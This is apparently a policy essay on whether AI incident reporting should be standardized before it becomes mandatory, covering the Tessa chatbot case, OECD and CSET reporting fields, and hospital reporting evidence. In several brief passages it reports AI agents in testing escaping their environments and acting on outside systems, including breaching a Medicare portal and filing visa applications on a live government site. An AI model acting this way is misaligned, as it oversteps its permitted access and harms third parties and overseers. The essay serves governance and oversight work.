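# Must AI incident reporting be standardized before it becomes mandatory?

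## What is reported, to whom, and what could be standardized

AI incident reporting means telling an outside body, usually a government agency, about events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had similar reporting systems for years. The European Union and three US states have passed laws requiring some AI companies to report, although researchers still disagree about which events count and what a report should contain. Some people think governments should agree on common definitions and forms before making reporting compulsory, while others think they should start collecting reports now and correct the rules from experience. The answer depends largely on what has to be standardized, and a case from 2023 illustrates how many separate things that includes.

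The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people seeking help. Researchers had built Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and the version they tested could only pick from a limited set of prewritten responses. *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (Michigan Public, 2023) describes how Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa in late May 2023. She got replies saying that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell sent NEDA the screenshots, and NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours later. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reported that less than a week earlier, NEDA had announced plans to replace its human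 helpline staff with Tessa.

It was harder to establish what had gone wrong. Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added a feature that composed new answers with generative AI. Its chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told her organization about it. In October 2022 NEDA had already passed on screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones, and Cass mentioned another episode in early 2023 that NEDA's chief executive could not identify. Anyone filling in an incident form on the day of the shutdown would have struggled to identify the cause, the start date and the responsible company.

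### Incident, near miss and hazard

Much of the policy work on the subject starts from the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

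- injury or other harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The clarifications attached to the definition make it broader than its wording suggests. Health includes mental health, property includes a company's finances and reputation, and use includes misuse. A developer can cause an incident before releasing anything, for example by infringing copyright while training a model.

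A *serious* AI incident is defined in the same way but requires more severe harm: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and the OECD counts near misses as hazards.

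*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adopts the OECD's definition of an incident but separates near misses from hazards. Its example of an incident is a fake image of an explosion at a US government building, which briefly pushed down the stock market. A self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty intersection is a near miss because something happened and luck prevented harm. Releasing an untested AI system to the public is a hazard, an unsafe condition that has not yet led to an event. A near miss has a date and a place, so a company can report it much as it would an accident. Hazards are far more numerous and may last for months, and Dixon and Frase warn that a duty to report them all could overwhelm the agency that receives the reports.

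Tessa is harder to classify. Psychological harm counts under the OECD's definition, but Maxwell was trying out the chatbot and saw at once that its advice was dangerous, and Michigan Public identified nobody who had fallen ill because of it. NEDA conceded only that the chatbot "may have given" harmful information. Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders association and had taken the 2022 screenshots, replied in effect that such language harms people every day. A strict reader could still classify the case as a near miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that the field is divided over such cases, with the OECD and the EU tying an incident to harm that has occurred and several public databases also including harm that nearly occurred or might have.

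### Three channels and two purposes

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) distinguishes three ways to report incidents to an outside body. Under mandatory reporting, regulations require organizations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, and organizations that don't may face legal consequences. Under voluntary reporting, an agency or professional body invites companies and individuals to report incidents and explains how, but does not require them to. Citizen reporting is similar, but the reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

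The Tessa case came to light through citizen reporting. Maxwell posted about it, journalists followed, and volunteers entered it in a public catalog, the AI Incident Database, where *Incident 545* now gathers 46 news reports. But citizens see only the chatbot's answers, not the software update behind them. They also tend to complain to the business they dealt with rather than to the government. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which 81 percent of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and 10 percent told a government agency.

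Voluntary and mandatory reporting also have gaps. Organizations often don't report when they don't have to, which Dixon and Frase consider one reason voluntary healthcare schemes receive few reports. A mandate brings in reports more reliably but misses incidents its drafters left out of scope. CSET calls a combination of all three channels hybrid reporting.

The choice of channel depends partly on whether the reports are meant for learning why systems fail, so that others can avoid the same failure, or for holding someone accountable for the harm. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and concluded that few systems serve both purposes, because the two often require opposite designs. Learning requires many candid reports, most of them about events that hurt nobody. In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under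 1 percent caused major harm, so a scheme limited to major harm would have excluded nearly all of those reports. Accountability requires names, serious cases and a recipient with the power to punish, and people who fear punishment are less candid.

US aviation deals with the conflict by splitting the work between two agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, and NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railroad regulator set up a similar scheme, also under NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Protection from punishment evidently isn't enough to get companies to take part, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard their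 technical data, would behave more like airlines than like railroads.

Some evidence also supports reporting for accountability. Wei and Heim cite a study finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent, possibly because the companies became more careful. A legal duty to report doesn't have to be punitive. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, points to the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, protect the person who reports, and require identifying details to be removed.

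### Five meanings of "standardized"

Calls for standardized reporting can refer to the definition of an incident, the trigger for reporting, the report's fields, the taxonomy, or the file format and recipient. Agreement on one of these does not settle the others.

The definition of an incident determines which events are included. It has to distinguish harm from near harm and specify how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or several, and Tessa's three episodes between October 2022 and May 2023 raise this question.

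The trigger is the legal test that decides which of those events a company must report, and it is usually much narrower than the definition. The EU AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", and California's SB 53 a "critical safety incident". Under the health part of the EU's test, a case like Tessa's would qualify only if someone had died or suffered serious harm. After a series of cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that none had clearly met the test in California's law. The New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same test. People who agree that such a break-in is an incident may therefore still disagree about whether anyone had to report it.

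Reporting fields are the items a form asks for, such as the date, the type of harm or the safeguards in place. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 fields for the OECD, seven of them mandatory, and CSET has its own list. Filling in even a simple field can involve a hidden judgment. The database entry for Tessa gives a single date, 29 May 2023, and names Cass as the developer, although university researchers built the original program. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing free text with categories broad enough that each holds many reports, because a narrative can reveal who was involved. This loses detail that an investigator might want.

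A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories that lets analysts count and compare incidents. The Tessa entry is classified under three taxonomies. One sorts incidents by the system's goal, its method and the technical cause of failure. CSET's sorts them by the harm done. The third, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, places Tessa under "lack of capability or robustness" and marks the failure as unintentional. All three can be right at once. According to Sidhu and colleagues, conflicting definitions create friction because they fix legal obligations, whereas several taxonomies can coexist and answer different questions. The choice of taxonomy still matters, however. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that, despite the OECD's definitions, there is no agreement on how to analyze incident data or compare it over time.

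The last two elements are the file format, which determines whether one agency's computers can read another's reports, and the recipient. Two incidents show why a designated recipient matters. When OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, Fischer and Presta write, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. The US government had a similar gap in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force declared that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, but put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process only a few days later.

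### What a law needs on its first day

A reporting law must define the event it covers and what triggers the duty to report. A company facing a penalty must be able to tell from the text whether it has to report, and a regulator must be able to show that it should have. Companies exploit vague wording. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers, under unclear federal rules on which defect documents they had to hand over, denied that defects existed or that the defects concerned safety. One later recalled its vehicles over the problem it had denied.

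However, a legislature needs only a definition that works for its own purpose, not one that every country shares. Sidhu and colleagues found that the EU, California and New York laws do not define "incident" in general. Each defines only the narrower event that triggers its own reporting duty. Legislatures can also revise a definition later. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. This exemption did harm while it lasted, but some states closed the loophole once they saw how companies read it, and consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13 percent in those states.

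The remaining elements can be imperfect at first. A company can file a short first notice and add the cause later, as Wei and Heim suggest for severe AI incidents and as the EU AI Act already allows. Analysts can apply a taxonomy to old reports, as the editors of the AI Incident Database did with Tessa. Companies can send reports to a single working address if someone there forwards them. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, receives notices of everything from chemical spills to railroad accidents and passes each to the right agency.

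Of these, fields are the hardest to correct later. A first form can be short, but the facts it omits may be lost permanently. A later analyst can reclassify an old report but may be unable to recover a fact that nobody recorded, such as which version of Tessa's software produced the answers of October 2022. Cass's chief executive said that the answers came from prewritten text, and the psychologist who helped lead the original team denied that her team had written it.

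### The positions

Those who want common standards first say governments should align their definitions and forms before starting their reporting schemes, because aligning them afterwards would be costly. Those who want a narrow mandate would now require a limited set of companies to report the most serious events, then widen or refine the duty as reports come in. Those who want voluntary collection first would have an agency gather confidential reports from anyone willing to file them, and make reporting mandatory only once the agency knows what is worth requiring.

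Few people hold any of these views in pure form. CSET wants mandatory reporting with a common list of fields, which it expects to revise. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a standardized, confidential federal reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, open to companies, researchers and the public. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) favors extending the EU's reporting duty to all types of incidents, ideally with a common taxonomy, and offering liability protection or regulatory credit to firms that voluntarily report near misses.

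## The case for agreeing on common fields first

CSET makes this case most fully, though it does not want governments to delay mandatory reporting. In the first of two briefs, Dixon and Frase urged the United States in 2024 to act while the stakes were still fairly low, and to write reporting duties into its AI laws rather than add them later. They also wanted companies to know from the outset what to report and what information to include. They argue that if every agency or state designs its own form, analysts will be unable to combine the reports.

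### A federal minimum and an investigator

Dixon and Frase propose a "federated" framework in which one federal body would set minimum requirements for AI incident reports and individual agencies would add whatever their sectors need. The minimum would apply to mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. A shared minimum matters more for AI than for many other products because the same model may be used in a hospital, a bank and a welfare office, each with a different regulator. Researchers already struggle to compare two public volunteer databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, because they collect different details and classify harm differently.

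Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. They would model it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which looks for the root causes of crashes and recommends changes but cannot require them. The reporting form matters less when someone investigates afterward, since a company often doesn't know the cause when it files. They also suggest exploring an AI equivalent of the flight recorder, which could save a snapshot of a model's technical state during an incident.

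### What CSET would put on the form

The second brief, from January 2025, contains the list. CSET compiled it from existing AI databases and frameworks, none of which covered every component, and compared it with reporting systems in transportation, health care and cybersecurity. CSET preferred simple categories to sophisticated ones because it thought people were more likely to fill in a simple form.

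| Component | What the report records |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss |
| Type of harm | Physical, psychological, environmental, economic, reputational, to the public interest, or to human rights |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors, such as a malfunction or poisoned data, and other factors, such as misuse or weak governance |
| Severity factors | Seven separate factors, described below |
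| Technical information | Standard documents on the system, the model and the training data |
| Context and circumstances | Purpose, sector, start and end dates, location, reporter, and safeguards already in place |
| Entities and individuals | The companies that provided, operated or deployed the system, and the people affected, including whether they were users |
| Incident response | What the company did afterwards, such as shutting the system down |
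| Ethical impact | An assessment using a UNESCO tool or the OECD's AI principles |

The seven severity factors are how acute the harm was, how many people it reached, how long it lasted, how often it occurred, whether it fell disproportionately on one group, whether anyone can put it right, and whether people could refuse or challenge the system's output. CSET does not combine them into a score. Cybersecurity has a common zero-to-10 scale for rating software vulnerabilities, but the severity of an AI harm depends heavily on context, and CSET left the design of a scale to later work. That is a large omission for a mandate, since most reporting laws apply only above some level of seriousness. CSET itself would therefore have regulators collect facts about severity before anyone has agreed how to weigh them.

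Near misses belong in CSET's proposed mandate because they can reveal a new risk early. They can also show what prevented the harm, which a report of an actual injury usually can't. CSET would leave hazards to voluntary reporting to avoid flooding the agency with reports. Developers and policymakers could still use the voluntary reports to improve safeguards.

The technical documents are probably the most demanding item. A system card describes a whole AI system, a model card covers the model's intended use and evaluation, and a datasheet explains where the training data came from. Public databases rarely include such details because developers often don't publish them and the databases rely on news reports. Under CSET's plan, companies would have to submit these documents with a mandatory report. Voluntary reporters would use the same form with optional fields, and members of the public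 could use a short version covering the event, the system and the circumstances.

### What the health-care evidence supports

CSET makes two separate claims, that reporting should be mandatory and that it should be standardized, and much of its evidence for both comes from US hospitals.

The evidence for standardization comes from health care, where a nonprofit, the National Quality Forum, drew up a list of "Serious Reportable Events" for states to use. More than half the states built mandatory reporting systems on it, but some adopted the list as written, some added, removed or reworded events, and others used it only as a starting point for their own lists. Dixon and Frase report that these differences made it hard to assemble national data. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general, found that definitions of patient harm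 still "vary widely" and that this makes national trends difficult to analyze.

This is good evidence for CSET's position, because the states had mandates and received reports but could not pool them. It also suggests that publishing a model list is not enough if every government can edit it.

The other two findings are relevant to whether reporting should be compulsory. Between 1998 and 2003, New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events. Over roughly the same period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state. The gap is so wide that the legal duty to report very likely explains some of it, but the two systems may not have counted the same things. The Joint Commission wanted reports of "sentinel events", meaning death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, while New York took reports in 54 categories.

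New York's system was also far from finished when it started. According to *Lessons Learned from the Evolution of Mandatory Adverse Event Reporting Systems*, by Flink, Chevalier and colleagues, the state had required reports since 1985 but introduced the system behind these figures only in 1998. *Using administrative data to improve compliance with mandatory state event reporting* (2002) describes large differences in reporting between hospitals and regions in the first full year, which hospital type and patient mix did not explain. In early 2001 the state ordered every hospital to search two years of records for incidents it had missed, and let hospitals report them without penalty for a set period. Some of the 11,028 events may therefore be late reports. The data were still useful. After New York issued new protocols, operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from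 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, although one year's change in such small numbers is weak evidence.

The last finding contains a mistake. Dixon and Frase write that only 103 providers had registered with a federal voluntary program, "a tiny fraction" of the country's 6,129 hospitals. Their source for the 103 is a list of patient safety organizations, which collect and analyze reports from hospitals. HHS OIG counted 108 of these organizations in 2023. Among the 44 that said they worked with hospitals, the median served 47 and the largest served 946. In a survey published in 2019, HHS OIG found that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with such an organization.

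The program did fail to produce good national data, but for other reasons. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which oversees it, had written standard definitions called the Common Formats, and its national database accepted only reports that used them. Very few reports reached the database. Between 2010 and 2022, no more than 13 organizations sent data in any year, and in some years only three did. Even in 2023, only 23 of the 44 organizations working with hospitals used the formats. Although the agency had a standard, it could not require organizations to submit anything, and it rejected the inspector general's recommendation to accept data in other formats as well. Doubts about legal confidentiality also discouraged hospitals.

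A reporting duty with unclear criteria also performs badly. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined 94 harmful events that hospitals had recorded internally. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them, and they reported five. Confusion over the criteria was a likely cause. One hospital did not report an infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the review found it had developed more than three days after admission. Its companion study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that staff often missed events because they defined harm too narrowly.

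Common definitions would probably help with both problems but would not solve them. The infection rules already use national criteria set by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, yet hospitals reported only four of the nine events those rules covered. They reported one of the eight events that state rules covered, though the sample is too small for the comparison to mean much.

A single form cannot easily serve both accountability and learning. One patient safety organization told the inspector general that the data hospitals send Medicare about patient falls were of little use for prevention, because Medicare, the federal insurance program, collects them to adjust payments.

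The hospital record therefore supports combining a mandate with a standard. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an influential advisory body, proposed a nationwide mandatory system in which states would collect standardized information, according to NASHP's *Adverse Event Reporting in Massachusetts and Other States*. Congress instead created the voluntary program in 2005.

### The OECD's 29 fields

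The OECD has the same aim as CSET but works across countries. Perset and colleagues say that governments should align their reporting before they set up national schemes because doing so afterwards would be "costly and inefficient", though they give no estimate of the cost. The OECD started with 88 possible fields from four sources: its system for classifying AI, its portal on product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor, and the AI Incident Database. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 that it considered important for understanding an incident.

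The resulting 29 fields fall into eight groups:

- nine on the basic facts, such as the title, date, country and name of the system;
- four on the harm;
- three on the people affected and their rights;
- four on the economic setting, such as the industry;
- one on the training data;
- three on the AI model;
- two on the system's task and its degree of autonomy;
- three on other matters, such as the action taken and how to reproduce the incident.

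The OECD requires only seven fields: a title, a description, the system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer, and the system's name and version are optional, so a valid report could leave out which AI system was involved. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report, including bystanders who may not know these details, but a regulator could hardly accept the same gaps from the company that built the system.

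The OECD's framework leaves policy to governments, which can use its fields for mandatory or voluntary reporting, make more of them compulsory, and respond to incidents under their own laws. It is meant to complement national schemes, and the OECD planned to test it by opening its AI Incidents Monitor to public submissions. The European Commission has since tried to align its AI Act guidance with the framework. Leaving these choices to governments makes adoption easier, but American states had similar freedom with the list of hospital events, and their data diverged.

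The OECD's and CSET's lists agree most closely on harm. CSET took its seven types of harm from the OECD, and both lists cover the sector, the place, the reporter and the people affected. They differ in ways that would affect the data. CSET's form has a category for near misses, while the OECD's severity field offers only hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster or "other", so analysts could not easily pick out the near misses among the hazards. The OECD asks for one overall judgment of severity, whereas CSET asks for the facts behind it. CSET also asks which safeguards were in place beforehand, and the OECD has no dedicated field for this. Only the OECD has fields for the system's autonomy and for incidents that involve several AI systems interacting.

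These lists came out within about two months of each other, and Frase contributed to both. If two groups with the same aim and a shared expert still produce lists that don't match, full international agreement is likely to take a long time. A government could reasonably adopt the shared core now and leave the rest for later.

### Patterns that no single report reveals

Some harms become visible only when someone combines reports from several companies. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They designed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten real incidents.

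The assessor works through the criteria in order. The first two remove events that AI did not help cause and events outside the scheme's scope. The third immediately escalates a few dangerous events, such as the theft of a model or a model's help with a biological weapon, even if no harm has followed. The assessor then groups incidents with a common root cause, rates the type and severity of harm, and considers whether the harm crosses borders or is irreversible. The last criterion identifies near misses that expose a wider weakness. Five incidents received the result "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The researchers also changed details of each case, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

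The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They were harder to apply to harms that accumulated through many small events. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images of people an hour. A single image might have fallen below the severity threshold, so the case qualified only once the researchers assessed the images together. The researchers found no rule for combining incidents in California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act. EU financial regulation, however, requires firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

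Combining data across companies requires common definitions. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found "severe disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a chatbot undermines a person's judgment, in fewer than one in 1,000. The two measures overlap but differ, so nobody can add them up or use them to tell whether a problem is growing across the industry. Gomez and colleagues want developers to agree on categories of harm first, then monitor them continuously, and finally set thresholds for reporting unusual increases. Similarly, bank regulators could monitor losses against agreed tolerances only once banks reported them in the same categories.

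This is a strong argument for common definitions, but it doesn't justify delaying a mandate. The same researchers say that nobody can set reliable baselines without far more incident data than now exist. They also favor mandatory reporting, because early warning signs are usually visible only to developers, who have the least incentive to disclose them.

The test was small, and the researchers were assessing their own criteria. Some results depended heavily on judgment. Neither the Grok case nor the psychological harm case reached the required level on the detailed severity scale in any single category of harm, but the researchers escalated both based on the severity of the combined incidents. They also doubt that even complete data from every developer would have revealed the Russian influence campaigns in the sample, which intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered.

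### When the form has the wrong questions

A standard written before the data exist may leave out information that later proves important. CSET based its list largely on AI databases, many of them built from news stories, and on forms for transport accidents, medical errors and cyberattacks. Those sources are a poor guide to the recent cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. An investigator would want a log of the agent's actions and a record of which tools and permissions it had, but CSET's list has no specific field for either. A system card describes how a system is supposed to work, which may differ from what it did on a particular day. The flight recorder in the first brief could have supplied the log, but the second brief did not include a reporting field for it.

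CSET expects gaps like this and recommends reviewing the list continually. It suggests publishing the components online so the public can propose changes or point out new harms, and letting regulators refine the scope of the mandate as reports accumulate. Free text could also help by preserving details that nobody thought to ask for, and Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, call for gathering both structured and unstructured data as incidents happen. CSET's own categories have already changed. Its January 2025 list divided the mechanisms of harm into technical and other factors, but by November a new CSET study distinguished six mechanisms, according to Mitchell (2025) in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*.

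Waiting for a settled standard would be worse than revising an imperfect one. Wei and Heim noted that by July 2025 no consensus had emerged on how to define an AI incident, and inconsistent definitions were still the first discussion point in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

But whenever an agency changes a field, new reports become harder to compare with old ones, and comparison was the main reason for having a standard. An agency can limit this problem by keeping a small core of fields fixed and revising only the others. The OECD's seven mandatory fields are closer to such a core than CSET's full list, provided companies must also report the date and the system's name and version.

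## The case for starting now and revising the standard from experience

The argument for starting now is that people learn what to ask by collecting reports. The AI Incident Database offers some support. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began building it in 2018, six years before the OECD published its definition of an AI incident. The OECD later drew on the database for the 29 fields in its reporting framework. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that this framework in turn prompted work on incident standards at ETSI and ISO, two international standards bodies. The people writing these standards could draw on years of real cases that volunteers had collected under imperfect rules.

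### How the AI Incident Database works

Anyone can submit a report, such as a news story, a legal complaint or a company's public statement. An editor decides whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database, and files all reports about the same incident under one number. The founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), explains that people often disagree about how to describe an incident fairly, so readers should see several accounts.

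*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. By mid-November 2026, the newest incident on the database's home page was number 1828, although the numbers are labels and not an exact count.

Researchers classify the incidents after collection, and this work lags far behind. In 2024, CSET's taxonomy of harms covered 214 incidents and the taxonomy of technical failures covered 188, each less than a third of the database. CSET meant its taxonomy partly as an illustration and never set out to classify every incident. Still, an agency that plans to collect incidents first and classify them later should budget for classifying them.

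In the taxonomy of technical failures, annotators mark each cause as known or only potential, and they save the relevant passage from the report along with their reasoning. This practice would suit any scheme that starts early, because a later editor can upgrade or downgrade the judgment when better evidence appears.

### What its editors learned

The editors have changed their rules several times. At first they gave incidents no titles, because descriptions changed as more facts emerged and contributors would have struggled to agree on the wording. Incidents now have titles, which the editors sometimes revise.

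McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a larger change. The database had accepted only harms and near harms, so they added a looser category, "issues", for useful reports of risks that had not yet led to an event. They also proposed recording repeats of a known incident, with the same system, similar causes and similar harm, as "variants", because a full entry for each would take too much of the editors' time. They expected different governments to draw the line between incidents and issues in different places. By 2024 the editors planned to align their "issues" with the OECD's term, "hazards".

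Paeth and colleagues describe the incidents that are still hard to record. Some have no clear start or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many of the families' children went into foster care. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and an editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. Other failures recur, such as crashes involving the same model of car, and the reports often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. Some harms affect society without an obvious individual victim. For example, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result.

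The remaining difficulty is missing information. Editors may not know which version of a system was involved or how many people it harmed. The company may not know either, because its logs were inadequate or a customer had modified the system. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even under mandatory reporting. They say this uncertainty should not deter reporting, just as it has not stopped reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

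That is an argument for collecting reports despite gaps, but it doesn't address whether governments should require reporting before they agree on definitions. Heather Frase, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote CSET's case for common fields. She listed the Responsible AI Collaborative, the database's parent organization, as an affiliation.

The database's editors also have an advantage over a regulator, because they can change a definition without exposing anyone to a fine. A company subject to a reporting law has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures whenever the definition changes, and it can reasonably ask for notice.

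### What public sources leave out

The database depends mainly on public information, which makes it a poor measure of how often AI causes harm. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the true number is probably higher. The editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, including a large group from Kosovo. He found the Kosovo incidents by working backward through the local press after noticing reports of manipulated election videos there, and he cautions against reading them as a sign that Kosovo has an unusual number of incidents.

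Technical detail is even scarcer. Incident 1828 concerns AI agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group, during tests run by another company. Epoch published the report itself but did not name the models or developers because it had not independently verified which were involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that aviation databases are much more informative because specialist teams investigate the accidents.

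### Starting with part of the problem

A government could limit the risk of a bad standard by starting small. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British nonprofit, proposed this for the United Kingdom in 2024. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, recommended three steps to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology:

- create a system for reporting incidents in the government's own use of AI, perhaps by extending its existing transparency standard for algorithms;
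- ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are;
- build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

The pilot would begin with the most urgent gap and could eventually take in reports from every UK regulator. The first step is attractive because the government can require its own departments to report without regulating private companies, and can easily correct a bad form. However, that step would reveal little about the developers of the most capable models, and Shaffer Shane found that existing regulators were unlikely to capture the new kinds of harm those models could cause.

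Shaffer Shane also wrote that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, over ten times the number the AI Incident Database held in the same year. The gap is probably due more to different counting rules than to missed events, so a pilot would need its own definition, even a temporary one.

McGregor also recommends starting small, but he would have governments collect reports of AI security incidents first and add other AI harms once they have the capacity. Governments already know how to collect security data, and companies object less to it. Companies have more to fear from reports of other harms because a written account of how a product hurt someone can become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor points to a March 2026 jury verdict holding Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, with roughly 2,000 similar suits pending.

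This sequence is practical, but it would delay the reporting of cases like Tessa's, in which nobody attacked the system. McGregor would have agencies label the data as security incidents so that nobody mistakes them for a record of all AI harm.

### Proposals for frontier developers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a scheme in which developers of highly capable models that could seriously endanger the public would report safety information to trusted bodies in government and industry. Independent experts from universities and civil society would also receive key information and advise developers and officials. Since much of this information concerns the model itself, the scheme could begin without a settled definition of an incident, though it would still need to specify which models it covers and what counts as safety information.

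Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system to the public. This would be a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the system cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if nobody had been harmed.

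The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the system to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega modeled these powers on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

This definition can keep up with the technology because each new system comes with its own claims. But a developer that makes few or vague claims would have little to report, and two companies could treat the same event differently. A regulator could prescribe the claims, but that would require much of the standard-setting that the scheme avoids. Ortega does not specify which threats a case should cover. The proposal also applies only to publicly released systems, so it would miss an unreleased model that broke out of a test environment.

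Wei and Heim don't propose a single scheme. In the nine industries they studied, companies with a legal duty to report usually report to a regulator, while agencies that cannot punish anyone tend to run the systems meant for learning. They list seven choices that the designers of a reporting system have to make:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability;
- who reports and who receives the reports;
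- whether to cover safety, security or rights;
- how close to actual harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who can know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with the report.

The seven choices do not include a common list of fields, and a government could make all of them for its own scheme without waiting for other countries. Wei and Heim's examples also suggest that a good system can collect reports through many channels. According to one estimate they cite, US aviation's reporting systems captured 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent that others had filed.

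### Voluntary reporting first

The FAS plan for a national AI Incident Reporting Hub is the most detailed proposal for starting without a mandate. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) favor the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the host because it works closely with companies on technical standards but does not regulate them. The hub would use the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards at first, and NIST could later build a taxonomy from the reports it received. The reporting form would have many fields, almost all of them optional.

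Croxton and colleagues expect companies to take part because reports would be confidential and cooperation could earn them goodwill with enforcement agencies. Companies that let the hub share redacted versions of their reports could also get earlier or fuller access to its data. Croxton and colleagues estimate the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. Robusto, in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, adds that Congress could use the results to base later regulation on real incidents. Careful companies might benefit too. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible companies for harm caused by the least responsible.

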